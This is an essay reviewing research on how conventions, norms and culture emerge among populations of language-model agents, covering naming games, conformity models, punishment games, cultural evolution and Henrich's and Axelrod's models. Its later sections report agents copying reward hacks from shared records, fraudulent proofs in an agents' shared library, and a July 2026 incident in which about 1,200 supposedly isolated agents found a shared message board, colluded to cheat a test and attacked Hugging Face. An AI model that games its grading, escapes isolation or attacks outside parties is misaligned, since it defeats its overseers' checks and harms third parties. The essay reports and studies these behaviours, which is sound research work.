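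Neither colour takes over in this version. Conventions reinforce themselves more strongly, since an agent whose memory is full of M tends to ignore an occasional Q. Making the chance of drawing each colour proportional to the square of its number of balls imitates this. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is 4/5, then 9/10 if red comes up again, then 16/17. After that first red, there is a 54% chance that nobody will ever draw blue. Under this rule, one colour is certain to account for every draw eventually, but before the first draw each colour has an even chance of being the one that does.

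A collective bias makes one outcome more likely than another. Suppose that red counts for 10% more in every draw. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, blue can still win through a lucky draw or two. If it starts with a thousand of each, blue almost never wins, because a few lucky draws hardly change the proportions and red's advantage has time to take effect.

The size of a population can affect which convention its agents adopt. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Running thousands of agents would have been too expensive, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five meetings, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of any size. In small populations, either word could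 become the convention. As the population grew, one word won more often, and above a certain size it won every run that reached agreement. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

In tests with socially sensitive words, interaction did not always strengthen a single agent's preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but large populations of them always chose "African". With "her" and "his", two models converged on one word and two on the other, although single agents of all four models behaved almost identically. Each population consisted of copies of one model, so it is unclear what would happen in a mixed population whose members had opposing biases.

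In large populations, a shared name is poor evidence of a group's own history. If every population of a model's copies would choose the same word, the choice reflects the model, even though it emerges only when the copies interact. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, go further and argue that such a regularity is not a norm at all, because for a norm, similar groups must be able to settle on different outcomes. That seems too strict for conventions. Driving on the right would still be a convention if every country had chosen it, as long as driving on the left would have worked as well.

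### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Agents in the naming game earn points by matching. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether agents would agree without any such reward. They gave half of a group one meaningless label and the other half another, such as "k" and "z". They picked one agent at random, showed it a list of its "friends" with the label each supported, and asked which label it wanted to support. They repeated this until each agent had chosen about ten times on average. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them to agree. The researchers swapped the labels at random so that a preference for one letter could not decide the outcome.

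*Science Advances* published the work in August 2026. It covers ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and for all but GPT-3.5 Turbo a single formula describes the agents' choices well. Let m be the majority's lead, the share of agents supporting one option minus the share supporting the other. If 30 of 50 agents support "k" and 20 support "z", the lead of "k" is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The probability that the next agent will choose "k" is

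P = ½ (1 + tanh(βm)).

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the majority influences each agent. At β = 0 each agent chooses at random with even odds, and at very high values it always joins the majority.

Whether the group moves towards agreement depends on whether this probability is higher than the majority's present share. With β = 1.2 and a lead of 0.2, the next agent chooses "k" with a probability of 61.8%. That is more than the 60% who already support it, so the lead tends to grow. With β = 0.8 the probability is only 57.9%, so the lead tends to shrink. It stops changing, apart from random fluctuations, when

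m = tanh(βm).

If β is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0, an even split, so no consensus lasts. If β is above 1, the even split is unstable and the group drifts towards one option or the other. At β = 1.2, the lead m settles at about 0.66, with 83% of the agents on one side and 17% on the other. Physicists call this a mean-field model and use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

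Full agreement requires a stronger pull, because in a large group somebody is likely to stray. When everyone agrees, the chance that an agent still chooses the other option is roughly e^(−2β). The expected number of strays in a group of N agents is therefore about N × e^(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

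In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models β also fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size they tested. When they split a group of 150 Llama 3 agents by opinion each time it failed to agree, they ended up with smaller groups that each agreed.

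They compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 stable relationships, and conclude that the best models coordinate beyond human scale. The comparison is weak because Dunbar's number concerns personal relationships, whereas these agents only had to read a list of labels. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that the experiment left out most of what real cooperation involves, such as dividing up work and resisting a majority that is wrong.

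The size limit may only reflect how well older models read long lists. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements with six models and found that agents recognised a strong majority, such as 75% to 25%, at every group size, but responded less to narrow majorities as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had doubted this explanation because the models could count items in long lists about as well as in short ones. But *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that β stayed the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents in three newer models, including GPT-5 mini. A limit on reading would also explain why large populations had less trouble in the naming game, where each agent sees only its last five meetings, whatever the population size.

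These agents had no coordination problem to solve, so their agreement is conformity rather than a convention in Lewis's sense. Conformity can still create the first shared habit, and agents have reason to keep it once they start to rely on it.

### From conventions to norms

Nobody enforces the winning name in the naming game. An agent that uses the wrong name loses points, and so does its partner, but neither is punishing the other. A norm, by contrast, needs enforcers, and they usually lose something by punishing. Everyone benefits when cheats are punished, but each member does better by leaving the punishing to others.

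In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a solution called a metanorm, a norm of also punishing those who fail to punish a cheat. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted his game for seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent took a test worth about 50 points and could cheat to gain about 30 more. The scores and the names of the cheats then became public, and the agents took turns discussing them. During the discussion an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another.

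With these numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds one in three. But a punisher loses 20 points and gains nothing directly. If others can impose a 90-point penalty for failing to punish, punishing becomes worthwhile once the chance of that penalty exceeds 20/90, or about 22%. This metanorm only partly solves the problem, because someone must still be willing to lose points to punish those who don't punish.

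The researchers scored each agent from 1 to 7 for boldness, its readiness to cheat, and for vengefulness, its readiness to punish. Agents punished most when both scores were high. In two of the ten runs with such agents, almost everyone cheated, and the others punished those who punished cheating, judging them to be disrupting order. In two other runs, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated.

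Horiguchi and colleagues present this as the emergence of metanorms. Like Axelrod's metanorms, these are norms about enforcement, but they protect cheats, because the agents punished those who enforced the rule against cheating rather than those who failed to enforce it. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson argued in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, good or bad. A machine society that polices itself may therefore not do so in anyone else's interest.

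In another version, the agents had short written personalities instead of scores. The most successful personalities multiplied, with some rewording, and the least successful died out. Over 40 generations, one of five populations came to consist largely of cheats, while two others quickly eliminated them. This result resembles the urn. However, five populations are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and each started with its own random set of personalities.

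### Whether the models already know these games

All of these games appear in the scientific literature, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to the naming-game results. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may only be reproducing what their training data contained about such games.

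Their test shows that the models can recognise the game when asked, but does not establish that they think of it while playing. If they do, this would explain why each agent repeats a name that worked, and it would make the agreement less impressive. It would not tell the agents which name to agree on, because the payoff for agreeing is the same for every name. It also could not easily explain why populations of one model choose "her" and those of another choose "his". In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues likewise emphasise that the group dynamics differ from model to model.

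Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program deletes an agent's other names after a match, which would make agreement automatic. According to the original paper, that rule belongs to a theoretical model that the team ran for comparison. The language models received a list of their recent meetings and could choose any name. The agents in the theoretical model also reach agreement, even though they follow only a few fixed rules and were not trained on any text, so a convention can form without knowledge of the game.

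The objection is stronger against the experiment on punishment. It took the terms "boldness" and "vengefulness" from Axelrod and based its penalties on his, and GPT-4's training data very probably included accounts of his work. The agents may have been reproducing a familiar pattern, as in the audited simulation where agents cited Heider's theory. The researchers also directed part of the behaviour by telling the agents how vengeful to be. Better evidence that machines can learn to punish comes from the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues, whose work Anagnou and Salge discuss. Their pricing algorithms learned by trial and error, without any human text, to keep prices high and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. The prices they settled on varied between runs with identical settings.

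Another limitation applies even if the models have never heard of these games. As Anagnou and Salge point out, the experimenters decided what was at stake by telling the agents to maximise their points. An agent that buys supplies for a company may have instructions to get a good deal and a trained tendency to be helpful to the seller, with no score for either. Researchers know much less about which conventions and norms would form among many such agents, because no table of payoffs lists their incentives.

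## When shared habits become a culture

A culture has to outlast its members. People still shake hands, for example, although everyone who began the custom died long ago. The same 24 agents play the naming game from start to finish, so the game doesn't test whether the winning letter would outlast them.

Researchers who study how human culture changes define culture broadly. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any information that individuals pass on socially, including beliefs, skills and norms. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, add that the information must be able to affect behaviour. They explain cultural evolution using three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: transmission, variation and selection. Adding survival gives four tests for a machine culture. Agents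 must pass a habit on to one another, the habit must come in different versions, some versions must last because something favours them, and the habit must outlive the agents that began it.

Shared habits count as culture only if agents pass them to one another. This rules out habits that agents share only because they run on the same model. It also rules out most of what the agents on Moltbook had in common, since they hardly changed one another.

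The variation requirement excludes a fixed text that an operator gives to every agent. An instruction file may reach each newcomer for years, but if it only ever has one version, the agents cannot change what the next ones receive. A group that has settled on M still meets the requirement, because it could have settled on Q instead.

A definition of culture that requires selective retention excludes habits that last only by luck. If each new agent copied the greeting of an older agent picked at random, one greeting would eventually take over even though no agent preferred it. Many researchers would still call that culture, and I think they would be right. Without selection, though, we have no reason to expect the greeting to work better over time.

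The survival test excludes fads and habits that exist only within one conversation. Human groups turn over through birth, death and migration. Turnover among agents could mean that an operator wipes an agent's context, starts a new copy in its place or moves the whole system to a newer model. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that some ideas can survive a wipe because agents write them into files that they read when they restart. But the researchers had designed these ideas to spread. Harmful ones spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of them.

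### A third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore thinks that machine culture may be the start of something larger. Her argument, which she set out in 2010, has four premises. This is how Blackmore, in *Temes*, gets to her conclusion:

1. If copies of a piece of information vary, and only some of them go on to produce further copies, the information evolves. New designs can then appear without a designer.
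2. Genes evolve in this way. When early humans began to imitate one another, they started a second process, in which songs, skills and stories evolve. Blackmore calls these memes, a term she takes from the biologist Richard Dawkins.
3. One such process can build on the products of another. Genes built the brains that copy memes, and memes led to printing presses and computers.
4. Machines now copy, vary and select information themselves.
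5. A third evolutionary process is therefore under way.

Blackmore named the units of this process temes, short for "technological memes". *Tremes*, a page on her website, uses a later spelling. In *The Next Replicator*, her answer to Edge, Blackmore (2015) went further and argued that evolution, not human design, would shape how machines think and what motivates them. She wondered whether people might end up like mitochondria, once independent cells that became the power supply of larger ones. Her conclusion about design doesn't follow from the premises, because dogs evolve too and breeders still decide much of what they are like.

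The fourth premise was the weakest when she wrote. She acknowledged that people still did most of the varying and selecting, and her examples of machines doing it were programs that recombined old texts and search engines that ranked pages. When a reader described following one link after another, she replied that the reader was still choosing. She said the crucial step would come when artificial systems did such searching "for their own purposes". Agents now search, rewrite and choose without a person at each step. It is much less clear whether the purposes are their own, because owners usually set the goals.

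John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology and former enthusiast for memes, had already objected to an earlier version of the argument on his blog Evolving Thoughts, in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009). He denied that evolution needs exact, gene-like units. Fashions evolve, even though people who copy the backwards baseball cap do not copy its precise angle. He also pointed out that copied information does nothing by itself. DNA needs a cell and an environment, so the whole reproducing system evolves, not the DNA alone. Finally, he saw nothing special about a "third" process, since every new species is a new kind of thing that evolves.

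The point about exact units is weaker for computers, where files are digital and copies are exact. The point about whole systems seems right, and it matters in practice because an agent's instructions have no effect without a model to read them and someone to pay for the computing. The same instructions may also produce different behaviour in a new model. The last objection concerns only how important the process is. Wilkins accepts that if people make things that reproduce, those things will evolve.

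*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides a small working example. In it, 20 agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, and the same model wrote the new agent's instructions by rewriting those of a highly profitable agent. Neither the agents nor the model doing the rewriting was told what the market paid for.

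Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers. Another market charged for each token of output, and its agents came to write about half as much. Their accuracy fell to 10%, although no rule rewarded mistakes. Successful instructions in that market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of its ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder.

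The team also ran populations in which the program removed and copied agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs this could be chance, but the model may tend to write more careful instructions whenever it rewrites them. Without this comparison, the researchers could have mistaken such a tendency for the effect of selection.

The instructions evolved by any reasonable definition, but I hesitate to call them a culture, because the agents never communicated and a program passed on all the instructions. The researchers had also written the rules of the market, much as a breeder chooses which dogs to mate. In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI threatened to bring "a new major transition in evolution", and Maarten Boudry replied that it was "domesticated, not feral". The market experiment gives some support to both sides, because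 people set the rules but selection still ruined a trait that the rules did not mention. Pilgrim and colleagues knew in advance that shorter working tends to mean worse arithmetic, but an ordinary operator might not foresee such a link.

### How a group gains or loses skill

Human culture is cumulative, improving over generations beyond what one person could devise alone, but it can also decay. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items, while people across the strait had hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania from at least 18,000 years ago, but none from the last 3,000 years or so. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that the islanders lost skills because too few people were learning from one another.

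In his model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, because they miss something. A few do better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of these. Two numbers describe the attempts: a is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied, and b is how widely the attempts spread. In each generation the group's average skill changes by

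−a + b(0.577 + ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first part is the loss in copying. The second is the gain from copying the best of many attempts, which grows with the group because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional attempt. It grows slowly, as each doubling of N adds only about 0.69b. The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution that Henrich chose for the attempts, a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution.

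Suppose a skill is hard to learn, with a = 6 and b = 1:

| Learners | Loss in copying | Gain from copying the best | Change in average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| 226 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |

The group therefore needs more than about 226 learners to improve. The general threshold is e^(a/b − 0.577), so raising a/b from 6 to 7 raises it from about 226 to about 616. Henrich estimated that isolated Tasmania had about 800 people learning any given skill. By his formula, the Tasmanians could maintain skills with an a/b of up to about 7.3 and would gradually lose harder ones. This would explain why their stone tools improved slightly while their bone tools disappeared.

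Critics dispute both the evidence and the mathematics. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* argues that models of this kind contradict data on other hunter-gatherers, and that the Tasmanian record does not validate this one. Other critics suggest that the result may be an artefact of strong assumptions, including the Gumbel distribution. If the attempts followed an ordinary bell curve with the same average loss and the same spread, the group in the example would need roughly 50,000 learners instead of 226, because exceptional attempts are much rarer under that curve. The model would still predict that larger groups find more improvements, but the thresholds depend on which distribution is used.

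Computers copy files almost perfectly. Henrich notes that perfect copying would make both a and b zero. Skill would then stay the same, whatever the size of the group. Even a million agents sharing an exact file would neither lose what is in it nor improve it. Machines could therefore avoid Tasmania's losses, but they would also lose the lucky mistakes that drive improvement in the model.

They can avoid this by keeping an exact copy of the best version while some agents try changes to it. The group then loses nothing when an attempt fails, so a stays near zero while b is as large as the agents' ideas allow. With a = 0 and b = 1, a thousand learners would gain 7.5 per generation instead of 1.5, and even a very small group would improve.

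That estimate is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but a thousand copies of one model with the same context are likely to try similar things, so they may count as far fewer than a thousand attempts. It also assumes that everyone can tell which attempt is best. If the agents misjudge, they will preserve a mistake. Even a perfect copy of a file may not pass on all the knowledge behind it, because an agent that reads another's notes has to work out what the writer left unsaid, much as a human apprentice does.

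Experiments support the point about judging. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), small language models solved mathematics problems, checked one another's answers, stored the ones that passed and trained on them. Their scores rose by an average of 8.8 to 18.9 points, depending on the population, and peer checking contributed more than any other part of the process. But mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, and training on correct answers is a standard way to improve a model even without a society.

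*TerraLingua* (2026) put agents in a simulated world where they had to survive and could leave artefacts for others to find. Their culture became cumulative, with agents building on earlier work, only if the population remained viable, the artefacts remained accessible, the agents could handle the amount of information, and their motives balanced creativity with survival. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped developing, even if the agents were numerous, intelligent and creative. Henrich's formula assumes most of these conditions.

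### One machine culture or many

Agents that influence one another need not all end up alike. Robert Axelrod, who proposed metanorms, showed this with a model in *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997). People in the model only ever become more similar to their neighbours, yet distinct cultures can last.

Each person has a fixed place on a grid and a culture made up of several features, such as language and dress. Each feature can take one of several values, called traits. A culture with five features can be written as five digits, one for each feature. Two neighbours with the cultures 27149 and 23189 match on three of the five features, so when they meet there is a 60% chance that they interact. If they do, one of them copies a trait that differed, so they now match on four features and the chance rises to 80%. Neighbours with 27149 and 50836 match on none, so they never interact. Change stops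 when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

The outcome depends on how many neighbours have nothing in common. If each feature has ten possible traits, chosen at random, two neighbours with five features have no traits in common 59% of the time. With fifteen features, this falls to 21%. Axelrod accordingly found that more features led to fewer separate cultures, while more possible traits per feature led to more. There were also fewer cultures when people could interact over longer distances and, to his surprise, when the territory grew beyond a certain size.

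Based on these results, networked machines should tend towards a single culture. Distance matters little to agents that can message any other agent by name, and agents built on the same few models start out with much in common. Separate cultures would need some other barrier to form, such as firms keeping their agents' messages private.

Two extensions of the model make me less confident in that prediction. In *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, Peres and Fontanari (2009) let each person also interact occasionally with one fixed broadcast source shared by everyone. This made the population more diverse. On very large grids, even a tiny amount of broadcasting broke up a single culture. If the same happens among agents, a website they all read would not necessarily make them alike.

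The other extension lets people sometimes change a trait by chance. In Axelrod's version, a border between two cultures is permanent, but with chance changes, two strangers may come to share a trait and start to interact. Small amounts of randomness can therefore wear away the borders, and language models usually have some randomness in their output. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011) found that diversity is much more robust if people respond to several neighbours at once. Its explanation is that a group can then discourage members from trying something new. Agents that tend to follow a local majority might preserve separate cultures in the same way.

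*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) ran Axelrod's set-up with 100 language-model agents on a 10 by 10 grid, using five features with five possible traits each. Over 100 rounds, agents with a culture of their own became rarer, and the share of clusters with at least four members rose from 0% to 38%. The paper presents this as confirmation that local agreement and lasting division can coexist. I doubt it shows that much, because there were only three runs and the clusters may still have been growing when they ended. Descriptions of Axelrod's model were also very probably in the models' training data, since the automated report on the experiment identified his theory by itself.

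### Texts passed along a chain

Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how memory changes stories using the same design as the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. Perez and colleagues adapted it for language models. The first agent received a text written by a person, produced a new one and passed it to the next agent, and so on for 50 steps. Each agent saw only the text before it. They used six models and twenty starting texts, and asked the agents to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

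They wanted to know whether the texts moved towards an attractor, a form that chains approach from many different starting points. For each property of a text, such as its length, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the value at the start:

final = I + s × initial.

The attractor is the value that the formula leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. If I is 800 characters and s is 0.2, the attractor is 1,000 characters and its strength is 0.8. A text of 500 characters would end at 900, and one of 3,000 at 1,400. After another 50 steps they would reach 980 and 1,080.

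Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were strongest when agents were free to continue the text and weakest when they had to rephrase it. Toxicity, a measure of rude or disrespectful language, had the strongest attractors and soon fell to almost zero. Testing a model once did not predict the result of a chain. In one task, Mistral's first text was less toxic than a small Llama model's, but after nine steps the Llama model's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's.

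A strong attractor makes it harder for groups of machines to develop their own culture. At a strength of 1, the measured property of the final text would not depend on the starting text at all. Any other chain of the same model would reach the same result, so an apparent tradition would only reflect the model's tendencies. Groups of agents are more likely to keep traditions of their own when the task is tightly constrained, or when they can store the original and return to it.

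Real agents form networks as well as chains. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) gave each agent the stories of all its neighbours and asked it to write a new one. Vallinder and Hughes, summarising the results, say that the stories changed in bursts and that denser networks made them more alike. This fits Axelrod's finding that people who can interact over longer distances form fewer cultures.

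Some shared habits may last because newcomers find them easy to learn. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of simple neural networks to describe images to one another in languages they developed themselves. The more a population's members agreed on how to describe things, the easier their language was to learn. Conventions can therefore gain an advantage over private habits when members come and go.

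### Generosity across generations

Vallinder and Hughes replaced half of their agents in every generation. They used a donor game, in which agents start with 10 units of a resource and a program pairs them at random. One agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives twice as much. Each agent does best if it leaves the giving to others, as with punishing cheats. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could not return the favour. But donors saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, and some of what its earlier partners had done.

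Each population had 12 copies of one model. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. This continued for ten generations. The researchers ran the experiment five times for each of three models.

Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little and those of GPT-4o became slightly less generous. In one typical GPT-4o strategy, the opening donation fell from 20% in the first generation to 6% in the tenth. Cooperation grew in only three of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 50% to 54% in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may be unable to grow if initial giving is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

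The researchers also let donors pay to destroy some of a recipient's units. Claude's populations did better with this option, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's populations punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

Claude's agents may have built up a culture of generosity, but Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that the model's own tendencies could also explain the result. The agents' strategies did become more elaborate, and in the best run the more generous agents often survived. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. If a model shifts every strategy it rewrites in the same direction, generosity will rise or fall without any selection. Pilgrim and colleagues later ran populations with random survivors, but Vallinder and Hughes did not, so their experiment can't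 separate the effect of selection from that of the model's tendencies.

Copying the successful can also make a whole group worse off. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who see how well other people's agents are doing and switch to the successful ones. Large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games tested, while groups of four kept some cooperation in two of them. This is the reverse of Henrich's result, where larger numbers help, because the users here copy selfish strategies rather than better tools. A better tool benefits anyone who copies it, but a selfish strategy benefits the agent that uses it at the expense of the group, and in a large group each agent bears little of the harm it causes.

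### Cheating that spreads

The clearest evidence that agents pick up habits from one another concerns reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it.

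Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents, which shared a record of each member's earlier work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated even though the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among single agents who received this sentence and fell to 4 of 68 among team agents who did not.

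The record had a much larger effect once it contained an accepted cheat. Of the agents who saw one, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In later experiments Vaid planted the records and varied how many accepted cheats they contained:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

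Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore spreads only among some models, as generosity did in the donor game.

The experimenter decided what each agent saw, so these results show that exposure caused the cheating. Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. For example, the agents that found the message board used in July 2026 may already have been looking for ways to cheat, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

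Vaid considers two explanations, and there is evidence for both. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may simply learn from it a method that works. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record labelled it as accepted, and a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every example they saw. In terms of cultural evolution, the automatic check was the selection mechanism, and it favoured cheating.

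Agents could also spread honesty. After a teammate's warning in the chat, 20% of agents cheated in teams where the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% where the system had accepted it. A second warning reduced cheating further. When an unlabelled record contained a single cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

To test how far the habit could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid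 did not assign the cheating neighbours, apart from the one planted cheater.

The habit thus spreads easily but survives poorly, which makes it closer to a fad than to a culture. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

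A lasting record could change that. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents with a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Agents that went there to learn good technique found fraudulent proofs instead. A newcomer to such a library could learn to cheat from agents that stopped running long ago. Vaid considers it an open problem whether cheats that enter a shared memory, or a later model's training data, would have lasting effects.

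## Leaders, division of labour and loyalty among agents

Dividing up work is harder for copies of one model than the naming game, because they have to do different things instead of all doing the same thing. Suppose a village needs one farmer and one miner, and two copies must each pick a job without knowing the other's choice. If each farms with probability p, they fill both jobs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If the model strongly favours farming, with p = 0.9, the probability is only 18%. The copies do better if they differ in some way, such as where they start or what they have read, and if each can find out what the other is doing.

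### Occupations in a Minecraft village

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes an early attempt to get agents to divide up work. The simulations placed from 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and build things. Players need some items to get others. Mining gold, for example, requires an iron pickaxe, and making one requires a furnace, coal and a stone pickaxe.

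Each agent had ten modules running at the same time, for tasks such as remembering, talking and judging how other agents felt. A controller made the main decisions and passed them on to the other modules. The designers added it because an agent could otherwise say one thing and do another. Agents cannot share out work if they don't do what they say. For example, an agent asked for a pickaxe might answer "Sure thing!" and then wander off without handing one over, leaving the other agent without the tool it needed to mine.

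Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, summarises the trials on occupations. In each trial, 30 agents spent 20 minutes in a village with the same mission, to survive and build it up together. Nobody gave them jobs. The researchers classified the agents by the goals they kept setting themselves and by what they did, and found 15 occupations, including farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths.

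The number of occupations is weak evidence of division of labour by itself. If 30 agents each picked one of 15 jobs at random, they would fill about 13 of them on average. It matters more whether agents stick to their jobs and take account of one another. The researchers tested this by removing the function that let agents recognise others' goals and intentions. The agents' work then became more alike, and an agent that had planned to farm might soon switch to mining.

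Occupations also depended on the goal the researchers gave the village. Scouts and strategists appeared when the goal was to strengthen its defences, and curators and collectors when it was to develop art and culture. The researchers came close to assigning these jobs, since a goal of military defence strongly implies scouts and strategists. The job titles probably come from human text, in which villages usually have a blacksmith.

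The effect of removing the social function is harder to attribute to imitation, because the model's training was the same with and without the function. But the designers had built that function to make agents sociable and controlled how much social information reached the controller. The trials therefore show that near-identical agents can divide up work when their software shows them what the others are doing. The shared task list in Claude Code does the same job more simply.

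An agent's ability to read others also affected whom it favoured. In another trial, an agent playing a chef had limited food to share among four hungry characters, and it gave more to those it thought valued it most.

### How an agent comes to lead

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, studied both authority and work by running 18 agents for 30 rounds. In each round the agents discussed who should produce which of three goods, then each decided how to spend its own labour. The agents did not vote, and none could enforce a proposal. Their division of labour soon became stable, even when they all had balanced skills.

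The researchers measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. Agents that made many proposals had the most authority, while wealth and the amount an agent talked made no reliable difference. This may be partly arithmetic, because an agent that makes twice as many proposals will have twice as many adopted even if they are no better than the others'. Still, if no copy has better ideas than the rest, one could plausibly become a leader by making the most suggestions and so setting the agenda.

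Loyalty in this simulation came more from its design. The researchers had put 12 of the agents into two families of six and built the agents to take closeness into account. The agents clearly favoured their own families. When skills were balanced, only 6.9% of proposals passed between the families, compared with about 24% if agents had chosen partners at random.

### The message board of July 2026

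The largest known case of agents organising themselves happened by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared space and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Working together, they tried to cheat on the test and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face.

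METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents involved in the attack organised themselves. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents differed in their tasks, arrival times and remaining computing budgets.

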